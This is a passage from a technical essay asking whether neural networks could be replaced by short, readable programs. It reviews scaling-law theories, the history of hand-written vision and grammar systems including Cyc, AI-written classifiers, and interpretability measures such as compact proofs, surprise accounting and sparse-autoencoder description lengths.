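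The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games written two ways, with the moves either before or after the final position. Recovering the moves from the position takes more insight than working out the position from the moves, which is simple bookkeeping. At larger computing budgets, the data had higher epiplexity when the position came first.

Data can have high epiplexity even when a short program generates it. Finzi and colleagues showed this with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change according to a simple rule about their neighbours. They trained networks to predict the row 64 steps later. At first, as the computing budget grew, networks that predicted the final row directly learned more structure, probably by recognising shapes that move along the row and what happens when they collide. Networks that had to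 write out intermediate rows did worse with small budgets, but above a certain budget they suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the rule itself and were applying it repeatedly.

Finzi and colleagues doubt that language has a short rule like this that training hasn't yet found. The candidate they mention is to simulate the physics that produced the data, which would take an impossible amount of computation. Their doubt is a judgement that their theorems don't prove. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, they prove that some datasets have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. This guarantees far less structure than they measure in text.

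### A long list of small skills

The quantization model gives the heavy tail a mathematical form. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that what a network knows comes in separate chunks, which they call quanta. A network either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. Suppose the k-th most common skill is useful in a fraction of cases proportional to k^−(α+1). A network that has learned the first n skills still makes errors that depend on all the rest, and adding those up gives

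extra error ∝ n^−α.

If each skill takes about the same number of parameters, the extra error should fall with the number of parameters N as N^−α. A network also needs several examples of a rare skill to learn it, so the number of skills it can learn from D tokens grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the extra error should fall as D^(−α/(1+α)).

This is discouraging for anyone who wants a short program. In the scaling law that Finzi and colleagues use for text, the exponent for parameters is 0.339. If the quantization model is right, halving the remaining error takes nearly eight times as many skills, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 900 times as many. Someone writing out the skills by hand would make quick progress at first and then almost none.

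The evidence for the model is mixed. Michaud, Liu and colleagues confirmed its predictions on toy datasets. They also sorted language models' predictions into skills automatically, using gradients, which show how training would adjust the weights for each prediction. They tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow the expected power law. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates how quickly the error falls during training. The text scaling law shows a similar gap. Its exponent of 0.339 for parameters implies 0.253 for data, but the measured value is 0.285.

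*Physics of Skill Learning* proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which a network learns skills one after another. It predicts equal exponents for parameters and training time, which seems closer to published results, though neither model fits every case. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the original model to networks trained repeatedly on the same text. Since repeating text adds no new rare skills, model size and the amount of distinct text both limit the number of skills learned. This extension assumes that the skills exist, so it isn't a separate test of whether they do.

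The most important assumption for program length is that each skill needs its own space. A thousand skills could share a hundred subroutines, just as a program for long division reuses subtraction, and the program would then be much shorter than the list of skills. The scaling laws can't rule this out, because they measure how error changes with a network's size, not how compactly someone could rewrite the network.

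### Facts and the procedure that uses them

Many of the bits in these estimates must encode facts, which nobody expected to fit in a short program. The procedure that uses those facts may still be short, in which case a language model would be a small program with an enormous table. Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate roughly fits this description, with 12 million bits for word meanings and very little else.

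Kolmogorov complexity counts a program's tables as part of its length, so a program with a large table is long by that measure. But people can still understand such a program. A simple spelling checker looks up each word in a list of perhaps 100,000 and flags any word that is missing. Anyone can follow this, because each entry can be read on its own. Deleting "accordion" changes only how the checker treats that word.

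Without some condition on the table, though, every neural network passes the test. Its procedure is to multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero, and its table is the list of weights. Finzi and colleagues prove more generally that, under a time limit, the description of any string can be divided into a procedure and some data so that the procedure is the same short interpreter for every string and the data contain everything specific to that string. A reasonable condition is that a person can check each entry in the table without knowing the others, and that changing an entry affects only the answers it is about. The spelling checker meets this condition, but a list of weights doesn't. Mollica and Piantadosi's table of meanings would meet it only if someone could say what each of the 300 dimensions stands for.

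One simple image recogniser has a short procedure and a readable table. It stores labelled photographs, finds the one most similar to a new picture, and gives the new picture the same label. The program takes about ten lines, and anyone can check an entry in the table by looking at it. But it works badly if "most similar" means having the closest pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, it is right less than 40% of the time. It does far better when a trained network judges the similarity, but then the network does the difficult part and the table explains little. This way of recognising objects, at least, still lacks a short, readable procedure for judging similarity well.

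Language looks more promising, since facts such as capital cities and dates of birth can be stored in a table, and people have built very large tables of facts by hand. It is unclear how long the rest of the program, the procedure, would be. The experiments on invented biographies and random strings measure only stored facts. Epiplexity counts a memorised date and a method of parsing sentences in the same way, provided each helps shorten the encoding of the text. If only 1% of the 90 billion bits for text were procedure, it would fill about 56,000 pages.

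## What happened when people wrote the programs by hand

Programmers have tried to write vision and language programs by hand since the 1960s. Most of the successful programs were only partly hand-written. People wrote some of the code and a computer fitted numbers to examples, so a short piece of code could depend on a very long list of fitted numbers.

### Vision before 2012

In 1966 an MIT laboratory assigned its summer workers to build a large part of a visual system. *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) set three goals for their programs, which were to divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe each region's shape and surface, and finally name the objects by matching them with a list of known ones. July was for balls, bricks and cylinders that didn't overlap, and August was for harder objects such as tools and cups. The workers didn't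 get that far, and naming everyday objects in ordinary scenes took several more decades. Papert had warned that nobody could separate objects from background without a lot of analysis of shape and surface, so the first two goals were really one. Marr later suspected that separating objects from background, known as the figure-ground problem, was several problems mixed together.

By the early 2000s many researchers had stopped trying to write a whole recogniser by hand. They wrote code to measure useful properties of a picture and let a computer learn which measurements go with which object. David Lowe's SIFT, from 1999, finds points that stand out from their surroundings, such as corners and blobs. It lays a 4-by-4 grid over the area around each point and, in each square, adds up how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions. This gives 128 numbers (4 × 4 × 8), which change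 little when the object is larger, turned or differently lit.

Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published HOG in 2005 for finding pedestrians. It takes similar measurements over a window of 64 by 128 pixels and produces 3,780 numbers. A trained classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and reports a pedestrian if the total is high enough. On a difficult set of photographs, it missed about one pedestrian in ten when set to give one false alarm per 10,000 windows. The program is a few pages of code and 3,780 learned weights. A person can make some sense of the weights, because the largest ones lie along the outline of a head, shoulders and feet.

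The ImageNet competition was much harder, with a thousand categories. An answer usually counted as wrong only if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features like SIFT and had error rates of about 28% and 26%. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, a network that learned its own features from the pixels. Its error rate was 15.3%, and the next best team's was 26.2%. By 2015 the winning network's error rate was below 4%.

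Hand-designed features lost the competition, but the systems that used them weren't short programs either. They turned each photograph into tens of thousands of numbers or more, and training had to set a weight for each number in every category. That makes tens of millions of weights, about as many as AlexNet had. The competition therefore compared two ways of dividing the work between people and training, and it didn't test whether a program without trained weights could classify the photographs.

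### A large grammar of English

The English Resource Grammar, which linguists began at Stanford in the 1990s, is one of the largest grammars written by hand for a computer. It converts a sentence into a description of its structure and a logical version of its meaning. For "Most cats that we have studied don't admire children whose dogs bark", the output shows that we studied the cats, that the dogs belong to the children, and that "don't" applies to "admire".

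The grammar follows a theory that tries to explain English with a few general rules and puts the details in the dictionary. A standard book on the theory, from 1994, presents only a handful of rules. By 2017 the grammar had 225 syntactic rules, 70 rules for word forms and 39,000 hand-written dictionary entries, all resting on a hierarchy of about 7,000 definitions. Flickinger and Bond (2003), after testing one more rule in it, concluded that a grammar with broad coverage will always need very idiosyncratic rules as well as very general ones. (The estimate of 697 bits for English syntax would allow about three bits for each of the 225 rules, which shows how much machinery that estimate takes for granted.)

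An early test used 20,000 random strings from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts. Only 32% of the strings consisted entirely of words in the grammar's dictionary, which had about 10,500 entries at the time. The grammar found at least one analysis for 57% of these strings, and about 83% of the strings it analysed had a correct analysis among the results. It therefore produced a correct analysis for about 15% of the whole sample. Most of the failures came from missing words, which are easy to add. Later versions predict the grammatical properties of unknown words and analyse roughly 85% of the sentences in edited text such as Wikipedia.

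The grammar often finds hundreds of analyses for a long sentence, and its rules don't determine which one the writer meant. So this program also has a learned part, a statistical model that chooses among the analyses after training on sentences people have annotated.

Even so, it comes closer than most systems to a procedure with a readable table. Anyone who knows the grammar can check the entry for "bark", and a mistake there affects only sentences containing "bark". The dictionary is also fairly compact. Assigning each of 39,000 words to one of the grammar's 975 word types takes about ten bits per word, or about 390,000 bits, not counting the spellings. At 16,000 bits to a page, that is about 24 pages. However, the grammar only relates sentences to logical forms. It can turn a logical form back into an English sentence, but something else has to determine what is worth writing.

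### Whether a grammar has to predict text

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, then at Google, thought that the search for elegant theories of language was a mistake. Physics has equations like f = ma, they wrote, but an informal and incomplete grammar of English takes over 1,700 pages. They pointed to translation and speech recognition, where simple models with enormous tables of word sequences had beaten more elaborate models that used less data. Their advice was to "embrace complexity" and rely on data.

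Many linguists would reply that a theory of language doesn't have to predict text. Noam Chomsky distinguished what speakers know about their language (competence) from what they actually say (performance). In 1957 he pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse had probably never occurred in English, yet speakers recognise only the first as grammatical. What people say also depends on their memory, their manners and the subject. A short grammar could therefore be exactly right and still predict text badly, just as the rules of chess are short and complete but don't predict which move a player will make.

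I think this reply succeeds against Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, since big tables could succeed even if a compact theory of grammar exists. But the reply doesn't help someone who wants a short program that writes prose, because that program has to deal with performance as well. The English Resource Grammar also gives some reason to doubt that competence is compact. It describes only what sentences can look like and mean, and it has still needed hundreds of rules. A linguist could answer that a better theory would merge many of them, and nobody can rule that out.

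### Cyc

Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in Texas in 1984 to write down common sense. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) complained that large programs took too much labour to build and were brittle, meaning they failed in situations their builders hadn't foreseen. Cyc was supposed to give programs general knowledge to fall back on. Lenat hoped that once people had entered enough of it by hand, Cyc could read ordinary text and learn the rest.

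Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that, after about a decade, the project had taken a person-century of work and produced roughly 100,000 concepts and about a million hand-written axioms, the basic statements from which Cyc draws conclusions. This is about 10,000 axioms per person-year, or 40 per working day. By 2017, Cyc had about 24.5 million rules and assertions, and the project had used well over 1,000 person-years. At one line each, the rules and assertions would fill 490,000 pages, or nearly a thousand 500-page volumes.

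Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and Cyc inferred that they knew each other. A person can check both steps, which is an advantage over a neural network. For each new customer, though, the company still had to interview experts and work through documents. Cyc never began learning from general text on its own, which Lenat had hoped it would do.

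The insider-dealing example also shows why the list kept growing. People who sit next to each other usually know each other at work, but not on a plane. A general rule therefore needs exceptions, and changing the rule can affect conclusions about offices, planes and cinemas at once. Reading a single Cyc rule is easier than predicting what it will do among millions of others.

### Programs written by AI systems

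Researchers have long tried to automate the search for programs. One method, genetic programming, makes random changes to a population of programs, combines them and keeps those that score best. According to an abstract in *Evo\* 2025* (2025), a volume from a conference on evolutionary computing, genetic programming still can't solve MNIST, a standard test of recognizing handwritten digits, without help from ready-made features or other learning methods. Simple neural networks exceed 99% accuracy on it.

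Language models can write code much more purposefully. Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, asked one for small Python functions that each measure something about a picture, and combined the measurements in decision trees, which classify by applying a series of tests. Their better method grows a tree one test at a time. It finds the branch with the most mistakes, tells the language model which digits end up there without showing it the pictures, and requests functions that would separate them. To separate 5s from 8s, the model wrote 30 lines of code that count loose ends of ink, since an 8, unlike a 5, is made of closed loops. The final classifier uses up to a thousand functions and 500 newly trained trees.

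Trees that used the written functions got 96.9% of digits right, against 95.6% for the same kind of trees on raw pixels, so the functions removed almost a third of the errors. On small greyscale pictures of clothes, the functions made hardly any difference, with 88.5% right against 88.3%. The program is also long, since a thousand functions at 30 lines each would fill 600 pages, not counting the trees. One of Poesia and Sampaio's chess programs uses up to 50,000 lines.

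In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write out the weights of a small digit-recognising network. They gave it no examples, and it had to answer in a single reply without running code or seeing the images. Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and other patches of ink, then matched them with several hand-drawn versions of each digit. Its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy, recognising most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s.

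| Digit recogniser | What came from training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights written by Astra | Nothing | 49.6% |
| Comparison with each digit's average image | Ten average images | 82.0% |
| Decision trees on raw pixels | The trees | 95.6% |
| The same small network, trained | All the weights | 96.7% |
| Decision trees on AI-written functions | The trees and the choice of functions | 96.9% |
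| ResNet-50, a large image network | All the weights | 98.7% |

The second row is the most interesting for readability. Its program is a few lines long, anyone can look at its ten average images, and it still gets four in five digits right. These blurred averages of real examples easily outperform Astra's more sophisticated detectors.

Some written programs rely on a trained network for the hardest part. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), a table that a language model generated scored 96.1% on an image task without image labels, but DINOv2, a trained image network, had already converted the images into codes for their content. The table only stored the language model's output and learned no representations. Nobody seems to have published the accuracy and length of a classifier in plain code, without learned weights, for ImageNet's thousand categories.

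The results for text are better, at least on narrow tasks. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, had a language model write classifiers one rule at a time. After each rule, their system gives more weight to the examples that the rules so far get wrong, and shows the model a new sample. The rule itself gets the weight

α = ½ log((p + ε)/(q + ε)),

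where p and q are the total weights of the positive and negative examples it applies to, and ε is a small constant. The finished program adds up the weights of the rules that apply, plus a constant, and answers yes if the total is positive. On tables of data, such as records for predicting who has a high income, typical programs had between about 5 and 14 rules. The method also clearly beat older rule learners at detecting spam and judging whether reviews were favourable. These programs really are short, and they run without the language model that wrote them.

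A high score on text can also come from something trivial. Poesia and Sampaio's method scored 98.8 out of 100 at telling AI-written text from human writing, while the best neural detector scored 99.0. One of the method's most useful measurements was the share of quotation marks that were curly. In the collection of texts used, each human text had either all curly or all straight ones, while AI-written texts often mixed them. This is a fact about the collection, and we can learn very little from it about how to write or understand prose.

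### How much the failures count

People recognise cats without knowing how they do it, so programmers can write down only the part that people can explain. Sixty years of failure is therefore weaker evidence that no short algorithm exists than it seems. The network that adds modulo 113 by adding angles learned a short method that few programmers would have thought of, and there could be undiscovered short methods for vision too.

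Hand-written systems may also have stopped improving because maintaining them took too much work, as Jiayi Weng argues in *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026), written under the name Trinkle23897. A programmer adds a rule to fix one case, which breaks another, and eventually nobody dares to delete anything. Weng had OpenAI's coding agent Codex do this work for the video game Breakout. The first version that returned the ball reliably got stuck at 387 points, because the ball kept repeating the same path without hitting new bricks. Codex added code that detected this loop and made the paddle aim slightly off to break it. After several more fixes, the program reached the maximum score of 864 without a neural network. But a ball and a paddle of known colours are easy to find on a screen, and Weng himself can't imagine pure Python code solving ImageNet.

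If maintenance was the main obstacle, cheap AI programmers should soon get much further than people did. Poesia and Sampaio's more expensive runs cost between 50 cents and five dollars each. If a well-funded search still failed, that would be better evidence against a short program than anything in the historical record, though not proof.

Many capable people have tried to write an image recogniser that fits in a few pages. Their failure is moderate evidence that none exists, or at least none built from operations that programmers find natural. Hardly anyone has had enough labour to write and debug one of 10,000 pages, so we have little evidence about whether that would work. Cyc was far longer than that, but its builders wrote it as logical statements about the world, and its disappointing results may be due to that choice as much as to the complexity of common sense.

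## How to test whether an explanation is simpler than the model

A hand-written recogniser only has to do its task well, but a program meant to explain a trained network also has to match that network. It should be simpler than the network too, since otherwise a reader might as well study the weights. Any readable program for a large model will probably disagree with the model sometimes, so a fair test has to penalise disagreements.

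A two-part code does this. It describes a model's behaviour as a program followed by a residual, the list of corrections that turn the program's answers into the model's answers. The explanation saves something only if

length of program + length of residual < length of model,

with all three lengths in bits.

Suppose that a program picks the same next word as a language model 90% of the time, out of 50,000 possible words. The corrections have to mark where the program is wrong and give the model's word in those places. Marking the places takes

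0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits per word.

Suppose a short program gets nine words in ten right, and we store corrections for the rest. Marking which words are wrong takes about 0.47 bits per word. Specifying the right word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, but only for one word in ten, so it adds 1.56 bits per word on average. The total is about 2.03 bits per word. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has 124 million weights, which take up 1.98 billion bits at 16 bits each. After about a billion words of text, the corrections alone are longer than the model, even if the program is a single line.

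A more accurate program only delays the point at which the corrections become larger than the model. At 99% agreement, the corrections take about 0.24 bits per word and outgrow the model after about eight billion words. This eventually happens at any fixed error rate above zero, because the corrections grow with the text while the model stays the same size. Anyone who claims that an explanation is shorter than a model therefore has to specify how much text it covers or how much error is allowed.

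If the model's word is always among the program's 16 next-best guesses, each correction takes 4 bits instead of the 15.6 in this example, and the break-even point moves to about 2.3 billion words. If the corrections also follow a pattern, a second program can replace part of the list. But a 90% score may overstate how much the program explains. Many words are easy to predict from the one or two before them, and a program could get all of those right while missing most of the predictions that make the model worth explaining.

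It is fairer to compare an explanation with the best compressed version of the model so far than with the original weights file. Zhou and colleagues compressed an ImageNet classifier to less than a tenth of its size, so an explanation of that classifier would have to be shorter than the compressed version. Nobody can prove that they have the shortest description of a model, since that would mean knowing its Kolmogorov complexity.

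### Surprise accounting

A short description of a model's answers may not explain how the model produces them. If a network outputs TRUE for every input, "always TRUE" describes its behaviour perfectly in a few bits, but a reader still has no idea why the network behaves that way. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a measure for this. It takes the network as given and asks how surprising its behaviour remains once someone has pointed out a pattern in its parts:

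total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts how many times the explanation "just worked out" for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be if the rest of the network were random.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

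| What someone has noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates are arranged | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also how the AND and OR gates are arranged | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so noticing the OR gate reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3) bits for each of the 256 cases. The NOT gates in the two halves are arranged so that matching wires tend to disagree, which raises the chance of a TRUE output to about 78%. Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half, so the OR of the two is always TRUE.

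The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and saves hardly more than that. It becomes valuable only with the last pattern, which takes 7 bits to describe and removes the remaining 91. Someone who searched for explanations one step at a time, and kept only the steps that clearly saved bits, might have dropped the NOT-gate pattern.

The number of bits needed to notice a gate depends on which gates are assumed to be likely. Noticing the OR gate takes one bit because ARC assumes that the gate was equally likely to be an AND. If circuits could contain twenty kinds of gate, the same observation would take more bits. Description lengths have a similar problem, since they depend on the language used for the description.

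ARC accepts a lookup table as an explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. A table of capital cities could therefore be part of an explanation of a language model. ARC intends a computer to find these explanations by adjusting their free parameters, much as training adjusts weights, so a low total surprise doesn't mean that a person could read the explanation.

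### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Someone who understands a network should be able to show that it works without testing it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a test, which an explanation passes if it leads to a short proof that the network is accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the test works however someone found the explanation.

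Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks have a single attention head and are right 99.92% of the time on average. They all use the same method. The head attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

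A proof here is a computation that takes the network's weights and returns a number, plus a mathematical argument that the network's accuracy is at least that number. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. The trivial proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. Testing all 16.8 million lists gives the exact accuracy but takes about 141 trillion operations. The team devised 102 proof strategies, most of which use what they had learned about the network to shorten the computation.

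One strategy tests only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Any list of four numbers has simpler versions like this, which keep its largest and last numbers and fill the other places with numbers from the same list. Gross and colleagues proved that if one of these networks gives the right answer for all of a list's simpler versions, it gives the right answer for the list itself. They still have to allow for the worst order of the numbers. A family of shorter proofs also uses the fact that the network's attention to a number rises steadily with the number's size, which lets the researchers group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group.

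| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Test lists with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

Unexplained dimensionality is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. A proof that tests every list makes no such assumptions, so it leaves 64 scores for each list. Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer unexplained dimensions, which supports the idea that a short proof requires understanding the network. The guarantees are also tighter for networks that fit the interpretation more closely, even among proofs of the same length.

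These networks have only 8,320 weights, and the proof that guarantees 70.2% leaves about that many free numbers. The strategies that leave the fewest still leave about 4,000, and they guarantee 67.5% at best. Gross and colleagues designed the measure to compare proofs with one another, but by this count even a good account of a very simple network replaces only about half of it. Although the copying is easy to describe in English ("it copies the number"), they couldn't shorten that part.

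The method failed when it had to combine small errors. The attention scores come from several matrices multiplied together, and the product is close to one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. A thousand errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 30, but a proof has to allow for 1,000 if the signs are unknown. Larger networks have many more layers in which this can happen.

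ARC helped to pay for the research and concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between parts, even though most of these interactions are accidental and never matter. ARC would rather assume that parts don't interact until someone points out that they do. ARC estimated the errors this way for the same networks, and its accuracy figures were much closer to the truth than the guarantees from proofs. Such an estimate can be wrong if a network contains a structure that nobody has noticed.

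Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, tried the test on a harder component. They studied transformers that add numbers modulo 59 by placing them on a circle. Earlier researchers had described what went into and came out of the main layer of neurons in such networks, but not how the neurons did it. Yip and colleagues found that the 512 neurons together approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one rectangle:

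∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π.

Here a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. This let them bound the layer's error without testing every pair of numbers, with work proportional to the number of weights. For the network they studied most closely, the bound was between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency, and the true error was between 3% and 5%. They also trained 151 of these networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, as the account requires.

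Their residual turned out to contain part of the network's method. The formula predicts weak scores for certain pairs of numbers, and it accounts for 86% of the variation in the network's scores. A simpler formula that doesn't predict these weak scores accounts for 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a fainter signal in the same neurons at twice the main frequency, which strengthens the correct answer exactly where the main signal is weak.

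### Counting the bits in a dictionary of features

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and researchers usually judge them by how few features they use at a time. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, count bits instead. They imagine sending a dataset of activations to a friend in two parts: the active features for each token, and the dictionary that turns features back into activations. The friend needs only one copy of the dictionary, so in a large dataset nearly all the bits go on the features. If L₀ features are active out of D, and each one's strength takes B bits, the message for one token takes at most about

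L₀ (B + log₂ D) bits,

where log₂ D is the cost of naming one feature. For an autoencoder trained on one layer of GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits for each strength, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376.

A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active features for the same accuracy, so it looks simpler if you count only active features. In the extreme case, pure memorisation, the dictionary has an entry for every activation pattern and exactly one feature is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this takes 13,993 bits per token with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. That figure seems to multiply two terms that their formula adds, and adding them gives about 2,006. Both figures are higher than 1,405, so this dictionary is not simpler by their formula.

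But a memorising dictionary only needs entries for texts that occur. In a dataset of a billion tokens, naming one entry takes about 30 bits and its strength another 7, which makes the memorising dictionary look nearly forty times better than the real one. The formula goes wrong because it leaves out the bits needed to store the dictionary, which are negligible only if the dictionary stays the same size as the data grow. At 7 bits per number, the 25,000-entry dictionary takes about 134 million bits, and the savings from shorter messages exceed that after some 34,000 tokens. The memorising dictionary needs another 5,376 bits for every new token, so the savings never catch up with its size. Memorising moves the complexity from the messages into the dictionary, so a count has to include both.

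The 1,405 bits also leave out the autoencoder's errors. The autoencoder reproduces 93% of the variance in the activations, and Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that comparing it with an exact copy is slightly unfair, but it may be very unfair. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve and are spread evenly over the 768 numbers, correcting them to the original precision takes about 5.1 bits per number, or 3,900 bits. The full message would then be about 5,300 bits long, hardly shorter than the activations. The saving is real only if the network can work without most of what the autoencoder leaves out.

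Counting bits seems to favour more sensible features. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on pictures of handwritten digits and compared equally accurate ones. Small dictionaries with many active features contained fragments and dots, and very large ones contained nearly whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest messages contained pen strokes that several digits share.

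Measuring message length also discourages some needless splitting of features. Suppose that two features, A and B, are each active a tenth of the time, independently of each other. An autoencoder can replace them with three features: A alone, B alone, and both together. This split looks better if we count active features, because the average number falls from 0.20 to 0.19. But it lengthens the messages slightly, from 0.94 to 0.95 bits. If A and B nearly always occurred together, the split would shorten the messages, and a separate feature for the pair would make sense.

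Besides brevity, Ayonrinde and colleagues require that a person be able to understand each feature without knowing which others are active. A dictionary of 25,000 features has over 300 million pairs, too many for anyone to check for interactions.

### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

An explanation also has to specify which of the network's activations correspond to which of the program's variables, because researchers need this mapping to test the explanation. They run the network and the program on one input, replace some of the network's activations with those from a second input, and make the same change to the corresponding variable in the program. They then check whether the network's output changes as the program's does.

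Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the mapping can be anything. Their theorem needs five assumptions:

- someone could list all the possible inputs one after another;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
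- the network does the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task passes the test perfectly on any such network. Roughly, the mapping can identify the exact input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and then choose activations that make the rest of the network produce the required output. The network only has to keep inputs distinct.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They trained a small neural network as a flexible mapping between this algorithm and Pythia, a family of language models made for research. The mapping reached 100% accuracy on test sentences it had not been trained on, even for models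 whose weights were still random and which could not do the task.

By contrast, a mapping that could only rotate or reflect the activations came close to perfect agreement only for the fully trained model. Flexible mappings also needed fewer layers as training went on. So the trained model contains something that the random one lacks, and the difference shows in how simple the mapping can be.

A fair count should therefore include the mapping:

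length of program + length of mapping + length of residual < length of model.

For a random network, the mapping would account for nearly all the description length. Restricting the mapping to rotations is an easier safeguard, but it assumes that networks store information in straight directions, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that they don't always. They see no principled way to trade a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. Description length measures both in the same units, though researchers who tried it on the older problem of reading variables out of activations didn't settle how to make that trade. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network is easy and would catch the worst cases.

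### Several explanations for one network

Even with strict rules, more than one explanation can pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could check every subset of its neurons and connections. They found 85 subsets that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and on average 536 ways of reading the neurons in each subset as logic gates. They also started from two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each could be running. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

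The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. None of the networks had only one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the number stopped falling at about four gates. In the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 subsets that worked.

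XOR has only four possible inputs, so the network's behaviour rules out few explanations. The behaviour of a model with billions of possible inputs might rule out far more. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may be misleading, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

One short program is enough to show that a short program exists, so having many explanations is harmless for that question. The number of explanations does matter to someone who wants to know which program the network runs, because two explanations that agree on every ordinary input can predict different results when someone edits the network. We can't always choose between them by length. Méloux and colleagues question whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node than its rival, and in their experiments simplicity never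 singled out one explanation.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, write that there is still "no precise notion of a valid interpretation", and test whether two networks work the same way without specifying how either one works. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether the two sets of variants have similar activations. They tried this on transformers they built by hand to run six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Networks with the same algorithm matched closely. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, networks that sorted the list in different ways scored 0.43 on average, and a network that sorted scored 0.01 against one that counted.

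If the method proves reliable, a researcher could explain a small model and then check whether the explanation also applies to a large one. On the task of completing sentences like the one about Juana, the method matched a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 2.8 billion. It works best when researchers already know which components matter for the task, and they rarely know that for large models.

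### Length and readability

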